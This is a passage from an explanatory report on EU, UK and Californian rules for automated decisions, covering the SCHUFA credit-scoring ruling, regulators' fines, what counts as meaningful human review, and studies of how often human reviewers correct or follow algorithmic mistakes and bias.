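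The ruling's wording determines how much influence a score must have before scoring counts as an automated decision, because the court gave no percentage. The English version, as set out by the law firm Michalsons, requires that the third party "draws strongly" on the score. The authentic German version requires that the contract depend *maßgeblich*, roughly "decisively", on the score, which sounds stricter. A lender that gives a score 40 per cent of the weight, alongside income and job history, arguably draws strongly on it. But if good earners with poor scores regularly get loans, the outcome does not depend decisively on the score.

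The ruling closed a gap in the applicant's protection. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's defence, the agency would not have counted as making a decision, and the lender could have argued that its own decision wasn't solely automated because an employee had signed the letter. Neither company would have needed an exception or owed the applicant the safeguards, even if the employee always followed the score. The missing explanation that troubled the German court was one consequence of this gap.

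A credit agency's duties now depend on how lenders use its scores. Suppose bank A refuses 98 per cent of applicants who score below 60, while bank B checks their savings and refuses half. A score of 54 is probably an automated decision when SCHUFA sends it to bank A but probably not when it sends it to bank B, and SCHUFA may not know how each bank uses the score. The safeguards are also less useful when they apply to the agency. A reviewer there can remove a stranger's phone bill from an applicant's file, but she can't grant the loan. If the file is correct but the applicant can explain why it misrepresents her, only the lender can help.

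Under the ruling, SCHUFA may still produce credit scores if one of Article 22's exceptions applies. SCHUFA has no loan contract with the applicant, but the lender's contract might be enough, because Article 22 requires only a contract with "a" controller, meaning an organisation that decides how to use the data. Otherwise SCHUFA needs the applicant's consent or a law that authorises the scoring. Michalsons notes that the CJEU sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German provision on scoring was such a law.

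### What regulators have punished

Regulators have rarely fined a company just for automating a decision. The broadest early survey, by Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum in 2022, drew on more than 70 court rulings, regulators' decisions and guidance documents, only some of which were enforcement decisions. Mike analyses cases from ride-hailing, food delivery, Italian schools, Austria's employment service, banking and a dating app. The best-known fines for automated decisions involved delivery work and consumer finance.

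| Year | Regulator | Company | Fine | Main fault in the automated decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Italy | Foodinho (food delivery) | €2.6 million | Poor information; no proper way to reach a human or contest a decision |
| 2021 | Italy | Deliveroo (food delivery) | €2.5 million | Poor information; missing safeguards |
| 2022 | Sweden | Klarna (payments and credit) | 7.5 million kronor, about €0.7 million | Incomplete information about how it decided |
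| 2023 | Berlin | A bank | €0.3 million | Failure to explain a refused credit card |
| 2024 | Italy | Foodinho | €5 million | Missing safeguards, among many other breaches |
| 2025 | Hamburg | A financial company | €0.49 million | Failure to explain refused credit cards |

The six fines add up to about €11.6 million. Ireland's regulator fined Meta roughly a hundred times as much, €1.2 billion, in a 2023 case about sending data to the United States. The €11.6 million total overstates the penalties for automated decisions, because the Italian fines also covered other breaches, such as keeping riders' data for too long.

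Klarna's fault was in its privacy notice, which listed the kinds of data the company used, such as contact and financial details, but not which combinations led to a refusal. According to Mike, the Swedish regulator required companies to disclose the circumstances that always lead to a refusal. For example, a lender that refuses everyone with two unpaid debts has to say so in its notice. Klarna could keep its software and comply by rewriting the notice.

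The Berlin bank had refused a credit card to a man with a good credit score and a regular high income. When he asked why, it gave him only general information about its scoring method. It was fined for not giving him the actual reasons, not for using software to refuse him. In the first Foodinho case, the Italian regulator accepted that the company could rely on the contract exception, but fined it partly because riders had no proper way to reach a human or contest the software's decisions.

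Austria provides a rare example of a regulator enforcing the ban itself. The country's employment service had built a system called AMAS that sorted job-seekers into three groups by their predicted chances of finding work. The service planned to introduce it nationwide in January 2021. In August 2020 the data protection authority forbade its use, partly because it found no law that authorised the profiling. A court overturned this order within months because it held that counsellors made the final decisions. In December 2023, two weeks after SCHUFA, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside, and the lower court then had to examine how far the counsellors' decisions depended on the computer's classification.

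This record suggests that regulators mostly enforce the explanation duty and the safeguards, for practical reasons. A regulator can read a privacy notice in an afternoon, but to prove a breach of the ban it may have to show that no employee took a real part in the decision and then defeat the company's claim to an exception. Complaints probably reinforce this pattern, because someone who has asked for reasons and received none has a simple grievance to report.

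Companies may still have obeyed the ban without being fined, by adding staff or dropping plans for automation, but the fines don't show how often this happened. They also don't show whether fewer people receive wrong refusals, because regulators checked whether companies had given reasons and access to a human, not how many refusals were mistakes.

### The United Kingdom drops the general ban

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's text, including Article 22, when it left the EU, but Parliament replaced that article through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, a company may make significant decisions solely by automated means if it has an ordinary legal basis for using the data and provides safeguards. That basis can be the company's legitimate interests, unless the person's interests outweigh them. The general ban remains only for decisions that use sensitive data. Those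 decisions still require either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority.

The safeguards resemble the European ones. The company must tell the person about the decision, let her comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if she wants it. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

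The change may matter little for the refused loan, because a large British lender could probably have used the contract exception before and must give the applicant much the same safeguards now. It matters more for a company that cannot rely on a contract. A British credit agency whose scores count as decisions no longer needs a contract, an authorising law or explicit consent to score people.

European regulators have mostly issued fines for missing information and missing safeguards, so a British regulator could still impose similar fines. But it can no longer stop an automated system simply because none of the three exceptions applies, as the Austrian authority tried to do with AMAS. Supporters of the British change could argue that European regulators hardly ever use this power, so a general ban mainly burdens careful companies. That argument depends on the power deterring nobody, which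 can't be established from the enforcement record.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed two changes that would loosen Article 22. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, but is separate from the part that amended the AI Act this year.

The new text would change the form of the rule. Instead of giving people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, it would say that companies may make such decisions only in the three listed situations. In substance this is close to the SCHUFA ruling, since a decision outside those situations would still be unlawful. Critics disliked losing the word "right" because courts might take its removal as a reason to interpret the exceptions more generously.

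The other change would have more practical effect. It would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. At present, a lender that receives thirty applications a day has trouble arguing that it needs software to decide them, because an employee could read them all. Under the proposal, that would no longer count against the lender. The ban would then restrict little in ordinary lending, and applicants would depend on the safeguards, as they do in the United Kingdom. The ban would still restrict organisations that cannot rely on a contract, a law or consent.

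Member state governments, which negotiate through the Council, resisted the proposed changes to the structure of Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early Council draft seemed to have removed them.

The governments' ambassadors then agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Summaries by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, and in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) describe its changes to the GDPR in some detail, from pseudonymised data to the deadline for reporting data breaches, but neither mentions Article 22. This omission is consistent with the Council having kept the existing rule, since lawyers would probably have reported a change to it, but the wording of the negotiating position would be stronger evidence.

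Parliament has not adopted a position. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) says that a joint draft from two committees in June largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from the civil liberties committee's earlier draft. The joint draft is not binding, however, and *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package. The privacy group noyb rated 248 of the amendments from the centre-right European People's Party as weakening privacy. The campaign group Liberties was surprised that the Council defended core parts of the GDPR while Parliament seemed readier to cut them.

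The political camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Parliament will probably settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it negotiate a final text with the Council. Until the two agree on a change and it takes effect, Article 22 applies in its 2018 wording, as the CJEU interpreted it in SCHUFA.

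## When does the law treat a human as having decided?

Article 22 stops applying once a human takes a real part in the decision. As the London Office of Technology and Innovation explains in *Humans in the lead* (2026), human review has two roles in data protection law. It determines whether a decision counts as solely automated, and it is also one of the duties a company owes when it makes solely automated decisions. Article 22 can stop applying to a lender's refusal only if a reviewer takes part before the refusal goes out.

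As Green warned, this gives companies a reason to hire the cheapest human who qualifies. Suppose a lender refuses 2,000 applicants a month and pays reviewers €30 an hour. Spending fifteen minutes on each file costs €15,000 a month, and spending forty seconds costs about €670. If both count as human decisions, the lender saves more than €14,000 a month by choosing the worse review. The applicant may then be worse off than if the decision were openly automated, because she loses the safeguards of Article 22.

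Only 1 per cent of British businesses handling digital personal data reported making automated decisions in 2024, according to a survey cited in *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Many others call their systems "decision support". The ICO infers that many systems keep some human involvement, but the label is weak evidence of that. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that in the ICO's own study of recruitment, employers said their tools only supported decisions, but often no human was meaningfully involved. The study covered about 30 employers, too few to estimate how common this is nationally.

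Companies have less incentive to use a nominal reviewer where the law makes it easy to automate decisions openly. A British lender can now automate most refusals if it provides safeguards, so using a nominal reviewer would let it avoid only those safeguards. An EU company with no contract, consent or authorising law to rely on would otherwise have to stop making the decisions by machine, so it has much more to gain from a nominal reviewer.

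### What counts as taking part

Under the European data protection authorities' guidelines on Article 22, companies can't avoid the rule by fabricating human involvement, for instance by having an employee routinely apply the machine's result. In a 2019 summary of the guidelines, the ICO added that reviewers must weigh up and interpret the recommendation.

Anyone applying the UK's new test of "meaningful human involvement" must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The ICO explained the test in its March 2026 draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (automated decision-making), and the consultation closed on 29 May. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the ICO planned to finish the guidance over the summer and that a statutory code, which courts must take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027.

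California's privacy agency regulates technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing and employment. The regulations do not apply if a human knows how to interpret and use the technology's output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision. Otherwise the company must generally notify people beforehand, let them opt out and explain the decision on request. Companies already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. An earlier draft also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, so a lender that relied heavily on a score would have been covered even if it added a human reviewer.

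| | European guidelines | UK draft guidance | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | To change the decision | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | To make or change the decision |
| Competence | Required, but not defined | Understands the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Knows how to interpret and use the output |
| Information | All relevant data | The data and factors behind the decision | The output and anything else relevant |
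| Time | No minimum | No minimum, but before the decision takes effect | No minimum |
| Effect of passing | Article 22 no longer applies | The rules on automated decisions no longer apply | The notice, opt-out and access rules no longer apply |

Authority is the easiest element to grant on paper, but it can fail in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, explains in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to be right. In lending, this fear is one-sided because an employee who approves an applicant with a score of 54 may have to answer for the loan if it goes bad, but nobody finds out if she refuses someone who would have repaid. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making*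 (2019), the ICO's remedy is that reviewers must be confident that the company won't penalise them for overriding the system.

The British draft sets a higher standard of competence for reviewers than California's rule does. A reviewer may know that a score below 60 means a high risk of default without knowing that the agency matches debts to people by surname and initial. She could arguably satisfy California's first condition, but she doesn't understand the limitation that matters most in the refused loan. The EDPS also warns that people defer to a system when its data seem too specialised for them to question.

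All three tests require the reviewer to look at more than the score, so the employee with forty seconds and no access to the underlying entries would fail each one. An employee who could open the entries but rarely does is a harder case, because the company can present her access rights as if they were a review.

No test sets a minimum review time, but the British draft requires a human to be involved in every decision before it takes effect. Spot-checks aren't enough, so a lender that checks one refusal in twenty has still automated the other nineteen. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement.

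Some companies would prefer to send only unusual cases to a human. The EDPS considers it a mistake to assume that systems will hand over such cases reliably, since they often fail to detect when a case is beyond their abilities. For example, the software would treat the stranger's phone bill like any other unpaid debt and so wouldn't send the file to anyone.

### Two reviewers in Kraków

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied these ideas on 4 April 2023 in cases drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one of the Uber cases, the company had permanently deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software flagged the suspected fraud, and then two employees on Uber's risk team decided what to do under internal protocols.

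The court held that this was still a solely automated decision. The AI Incident Database quotes its finding that the human intervention was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The team worked remotely in Kraków, the drivers had no opportunity to be heard, and Uber hadn't made the reviewers' qualifications clear. WageIndicator's April 2023 summary says Uber had not shown that the review was more than a token. The court expected Uber to show what the two employees had contributed, so it didn't need proof that they had ignored the files.

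Uber lost even though its reviewers had the formal power to decide, because they had heard only the company's side and nobody could tell whether they were competent to assess it. Having two people sign off didn't make up for either problem.

In the Ola case, the drivers asked about a "fraud probability score", an earnings profile and the way the company allocated journeys. In 2021, a lower court had ordered Ola to explain the logic of one fully automated decision. van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation. The appeal court also treated fraud scores and the allocation of journeys as automated decisions. The CJEU took a similar view eight months later in SCHUFA, finding that producing a score can itself be a decision.

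The drivers mostly won information, because the companies owed them an explanation of any decision covered by the ban on solely automated decisions. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) notes that the court also refused to let trade secrets justify withholding relevant information. An explanation could help a driver challenge the fraud allegation, but it didn't reopen his account.

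In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for breaching the ban on automated decisions. The fine was about 70 times the six fines in the earlier table combined. According to EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automation.

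CNIL, the French regulator, worked on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) gives the reason as a "complete absence of human intervention". It lists temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. It does not list permanent deactivations for fraud, which the Kraków team reviewed. The Dutch authority could therefore fine Uber without judging the quality of anyone's review.

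Uber has appealed. Formosa Deportiva's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966m for automating driver suspensions* reports Uber's claims that it never automated permanent deactivations and that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. If the fine stands, companies will have a strong reason to involve a person in such decisions. Their choice between a competent reviewer and a nominal one will depend on whether regulators also punish inadequate human reviews.

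### Oversight without an exit

The EU's AI Act also sets standards for human oversight, but meeting them doesn't exempt a company from the Act. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, override or reverse a result, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, such as a lender or employer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

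A lender that does all this still has a high-risk system and must meet the Act's other duties, such as keeping logs and telling applicants about the system. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* notes that software for recruitment or for evaluating staff may be high-risk even if a human formally makes the final decision. The Act exempts some listed systems that don't materially influence decisions, such as those that only do narrow procedural tasks, but it never exempts systems that profile people. Credit scores and most software that ranks job applicants therefore don't qualify.

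A company could still appoint the cheapest overseer who seems to satisfy Article 26 of the AI Act, but it would gain less than under Article 22 of the GDPR. The AI Act requires that a capable person can oversee the system and intervene, not that a human approve each refusal. A lender that lets software refuse applicants under such a person's supervision may therefore comply with the AI Act and still need an exception under Article 22.

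The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each of them wrongly confirms 20 per cent of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4 per cent. But the same strong resemblance may fool both of them, and in the worst case they make identical mistakes and both still confirm 20 per cent.

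EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. These are among the fields where a false match can do the most harm.

None of this has a track record yet. The duties for high-risk systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and biometrics were due to apply in August 2026, but this year's amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027. Any improvement in European lending or hiring before then must have another cause.

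### What an inspector could measure

An inspector could start with review time. If one employee signs 600 refusals in an eight-hour day, she has at most 48 seconds for each. The inspector can calculate this from staffing records alone. Review time is better at exposing bad reviews than at confirming good ones, because a file may stay open while the reviewer is away.

How often reviewers override the machine doesn't by itself show whether they are assessing the cases. The ICO suggested in 2019 that companies monitor reviewers who routinely agree with the machine and can't show that they have genuinely assessed the cases. The second condition is essential, because a reviewer who agrees with a good system may be doing her job well. Police officers in Durham frequently followed a tool that predicted reoffending, and the EDPS treats this as a classic case of automation bias. But officers who had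 studied each case carefully might also have agreed with the tool most of the time.

A high override rate proves little either. Suppose independent experts recheck 1,000 automatic refusals and find that 50 were wrong. One reviewer reverses exactly those 50. Another has heard that her employer wants to see some overrides, so she reverses 50 at random. Both have an override rate of 5 per cent, but on average the second reviewer corrects two or three mistakes and approves 47 or 48 people whom the lender was right to refuse.

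To tell a careful reviewer from a random one, the inspector needs separate override rates for wrong and correct refusals. The careful reviewer reverses all of the wrong refusals and none of the correct ones, while the random reviewer reverses about 5 per cent of each. When the two rates are equal, a reversal gives no information about whether the machine was wrong.

This requires a known error rate. Lenders can't supply one for their predictions of repayment, but errors in the data are easier to measure. An inspector can check a sample of debts against creditors' records and count how many were recorded against the wrong person.

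The inspector can also add invented applications to the queue, some containing a debt with the wrong date of birth, and count how many of these errors the reviewers catch. Airports test X-ray screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into scans of luggage. The sample has to be reasonably large. If reviewers catch 6 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 15 to 52 per cent. If they catch 30 of 100, the range narrows to between 22 and 40 per cent. Because a reviewer who reversed every refusal would catch every planted error, the invented files should also include correct refusals.

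Planted errors test only whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistake the inspector thought to include. They work well for simple errors, such as a misfiled phone bill, but poorly for cases that call for judgement, such as an applicant with unusual circumstances. Reviewers may also take more care if they learn that a test is under way, so it is better to spread the invented files over several months.

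Applicants can't do this checking themselves. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, point out that people have no right to find out about the human whose involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. They would make companies show that the human contributes something, using the impact assessments that the GDPR already requires for risky uses of data. Under the British draft, companies are to record how the human took part in each decision. An inspector could check the reviewer's involvement from a record of the entries she opened and her reasons for agreeing, but not from a signature and a date.

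## Do human reviewers correct the machine's mistakes?

A reviewer who reverses a larger share of the machine's wrong refusals than of its correct ones shows some skill, but she may still add more mistakes than she removes if few of the refusals were wrong.

### The arithmetic of review

Let *e* be the share of cases the machine gets wrong. The reviewer overturns a share *c* of its wrong outputs and a share *f* of its right ones. After her review, the share of wrong decisions is

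*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term is the machine's mistakes that she misses, and the second is the mistakes she makes herself. Review reduces errors only if *f*/*c* is below *e*/(1 − *e*), so more than half of the outputs she overrides must be wrong.

Suppose the machine decides 10,000 cases and gets 500 of them (5 per cent) wrong. A reviewer overturns 30 per cent of the wrong decisions and 2 per cent of the 9,500 right ones. She corrects 150 mistakes but introduces 190 new ones, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 500 to 540. If she overturned only 1 per cent of the right decisions, she would introduce 95 mistakes and the number of wrong decisions would fall to 445.

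A reviewer who improves the results of a poor machine can worsen those of a good one. This table keeps *c* at 30 per cent and *f* at 2 per cent and changes only the machine.

| Machine's mistakes in 10,000 cases | Reviewer corrects | Reviewer adds | Mistakes after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 198 | 268 |
| 500 | 150 | 190 | 540 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 180 | 880 |
| 2,000 | 600 | 160 | 1,560 |

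The reviewer corrects as many mistakes as she introduces when the machine is wrong in 6.25 per cent of cases. If the machine's error rate falls below that, her employer would make fewer mistakes without her unless she becomes more careful about overturning its decisions.

The formula gives all mistakes equal weight, but a legislator may not. Suppose the 10,000 cases are loan refusals. The reviewer's 150 corrections then give loans to people who will repay them, and the 190 new mistakes give loans to people who will default. A legislator who considers a wrong refusal three times as bad as a bad loan would value the corrections at 450 and the new mistakes at 190, and would keep the reviewer.

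People sometimes disagree about which outputs are wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the Act requires overseers to protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy, and that it is unclear whether an employer's overseer has to accept the developer's idea of fair hiring. Without an agreed right answer, *c* and *f* have no definite values. The paper concludes that expert testimony is, for now, the only workable way to prove that automation bias affected a decision.

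### People alone, machines alone, and both together

Laboratory researchers can compare how well people do alone, how well AI does alone, and how well they do together, but legislatures almost never create the conditions for this comparison. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured all three. In over 95 per cent of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output.

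Hedges' *g* is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People working with AI did better than people alone by a *g* of 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23.

In these experiments, a ban that left people to decide alone would usually have reduced accuracy compared with letting a person use the tool and make the final decision. Where the AI was better than people, letting it decide alone would have been even more accurate. These results cover only measured performance, not the other reasons for wanting a human to decide.

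The averages hide a large difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
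| Identifying birds | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

The AI's error rate was 27 per cent in both tasks. In the bird task, the final error rate was 10 per cent, so people must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's mistakes. In the hotel review task, the final error rate rose to 31 per cent, so people must have overturned more than 5 per cent of the AI's correct answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

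This is a problem for laws that require human review of accurate software. Agencies usually buy a tool because it predicts better than their staff, and Green points out that they then ask the same staff to check it.

Giving reviewers more information about the software may not help much. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference to how well people and software performed together. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. The British draft guidance requires reviewers to understand a system's logic. This may be worthwhile for other reasons, but these experiments give little reason to expect it to reduce mistakes.

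Green and Yiling Chen had found the same pattern in experiments they ran in 2019. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports that people in these experiments who saw an algorithm's recommendation predicted more accurately than people who didn't, but still significantly less accurately than the algorithm. The advice reduced false alarms for both Black and white defendants, but its effect among high-risk defendants differed by race. These experiments shaped much of the early scepticism about human review, and the larger collection of studies has since shown when that scepticism is justified.

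Laboratory results may not carry over to offices. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) objects that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks and proxy measures. The experiments may understate what a well-equipped reviewer can do, because participants usually can't telephone an applicant or open a second database. They may also overstate what an ordinary reviewer does, because participants haven't already reviewed hundreds of files that day.

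### Following wrong advice

Automation bias lowers *c*. Most laboratory studies of advice test whether people follow wrong recommendations, not whether they overlook problems that the system didn't flag. A lender that sends reviewers only the applications its software flags as uncertain is exposed to both kinds of error.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer. A company can therefore influence its override rate by how it designs a form. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a written memo, some reviewers who have noticed a mistake will let it pass.

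Experts also sometimes follow mistaken AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25 per cent threshold. The switch corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 38 times, though the difference is too small to rule out chance.

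The study reports automation bias in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. That rate is low partly because the 560 include all the assessments in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. If the AI had been wrong in 100 of them, the experts would have given up a right answer in 38 per cent of the cases where they could have caught a mistake. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares people at the United States Military Academy with the general public, reports rates of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent for its two groups. A legislator who wants to know how many mistakes reviewers will catch should check which cases such percentages are based on.

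Time pressure did not make the experts give in to wrong advice more often, but it seemed to make their resulting estimates less accurate. They had formed their own opinion before seeing the AI's. Green lists this among the more promising ways to improve review, but it evidently doesn't stop people from abandoning a correct opinion.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate.

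### Discriminatory advice

Many laws rely on human oversight to prevent discrimination as well as error. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with professionals to test whether oversight prevents discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

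The researchers first asked 528 Germans and Italians to do sums for five minutes and play a game in which they could return borrowed money or keep it. The sums stood in for job performance and the game for repaying a loan. They then trained two kinds of model to predict who would do well. The "generic" model used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, and the "fair" model left out gender and nationality. Then 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either with one of the models or without AI. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

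The researchers warned the professionals that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, but the professionals followed it as readily as the fair one.

Professionals without AI somewhat favoured women. Those with the fair model treated men and women about equally. The generic model strongly favoured men, and professionals who used it discriminated against women. It also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

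The experiment distinguishes the effect of banning an input from the effect of requiring a human to decide. Leaving gender out of the model, as an input ban would require, changed how the professionals treated women. Having a human make the final decision did not prevent the generic model's discrimination, even when that person had been warned, and the warning did not make the professionals follow that model less.

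Yet these professionals often did not follow the model. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by following the AI every time, and they earned no more than colleagues without it. They ignored much of its good advice and still absorbed some of its bias, so a high override rate does not prove that reviewers are resisting discrimination.

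In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted guidance on when to override the machine, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. The centre's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found much closer agreement with biased advice. They recruited 575 people online in the United States to screen résumés for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner, and got usable data from 528. Each participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Of the four qualified candidates, two were white and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was clearly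 unsuitable, and the researchers discarded any trial in which someone chose that résumé, so each valid choice included either two white candidates and one other, or one white candidate and two others.

Without AI advice, participants chose a white majority for high-status jobs 49 per cent of the time. This rose to 90 per cent when the AI recommended only the two white candidates, and fell to 9 per cent when it recommended only the non-white candidates. When the AI's recommendations were milder, mostly based on the racial preferences of real language models, participants' choices closely matched its rates, with no statistically significant difference.

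These figures give impact ratios of about 0.99 without advice and 0.58 with the advice that recommended only white candidates. The lowest possible ratio was 0.5, because everyone had to choose at least one non-white candidate. Human review therefore removed very little of the bias that the design allowed.

Participants who thought the recommendations were poor still changed their choices, and so did people with hiring experience. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to make people choose candidates who defied stereotypes 13 per cent more often, though none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

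The experiment probably overstates how far people would follow biased advice against their own judgement. The four suitable candidates were about equally qualified, so participants could follow the AI's preference without choosing a weaker candidate. With only a minute for each résumé, its recommendation was a convenient tie-breaker. If one candidate had been clearly better, more participants might have resisted. But many real shortlists contain close calls, and a small preference repeated across thousands of them can produce a large disparate impact. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop do not adequately address this impact.

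### Reviewers who know more than the software

The best evidence for human review comes from a fault in a child-welfare system. Staff at a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would later have to leave home scored 18 or more, the tool labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

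The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so staff had seen wrong scores in some cases. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores the tool should have shown. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. The researchers also found that the tool did not significantly change racial and economic disparities in decisions.

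The workers were making decisions about real families, so this result carries more weight than another laboratory test would. It shows that *c* was higher than *f*, but that alone doesn't establish that their overrides reduced errors. The tool was only slightly wrong in most of the affected cases, so *e* may have been low, and the workers would then have needed to be very selective for their overrides to reduce errors. The comparison also uses the recalculated score as the correct answer, so it shows that staff could tell when the software had gone wrong but doesn't show that children were safer.

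They could do so because they heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records themselves. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) emphasises that when the tool miscalculated a family's history with child welfare services, the staff had access to the correct history.

The refused loan is a similar case, since a reviewer who can open the phone bill entry can correct it without being good at prediction. But if the file is accurate and the question is whether the applicant will lose her job next year, the reviewer can't predict the answer any better than the software can. A duty to review is therefore more likely to correct false data than to improve forecasts.

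HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studied lending decisions, considers human judgement indispensable in credit, particularly in ambiguous cases. That is plausible if the loan officer can ask for a missing document or hear why last year's income was unusual, but she has no obvious advantage if she only reviews the same file the machine used.

Some designers make the software withhold uncertain predictions and leave those decisions to a person. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, examine how this affects different groups. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 when the model gives one outcome a 100 per cent chance and 1 when it gives both outcomes a 50 per cent chance. If a bank withheld every prediction with an entropy above 0.9, its loan officers would decide without help whenever the predicted chance of default was between about 32 and 68 per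 cent.

Groups that are underrepresented in lending data tend to have more applicants in that range. Those applicants would wait longer, and their results would depend more on which officer they got. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could amount to unlawful discrimination under British law, even though the threshold is the same for everyone. They prefer showing the prediction with a warning that it is uncertain, but acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such warnings improve decisions.

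### How often staff overrule the machine

Override rates vary widely in practice. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could receive. Clerks were allowed to change a profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases.

The clerks were formally the final decision-makers, but they changed fewer than 1 per cent of the software's decisions, so the software determined most outcomes. The profiles might have been right, but the clerks can't have reduced the error rate by more than one percentage point. If the software was wrong about 10 per cent of the unemployed, the clerks corrected less than a tenth of its mistakes, even if every change was an improvement.

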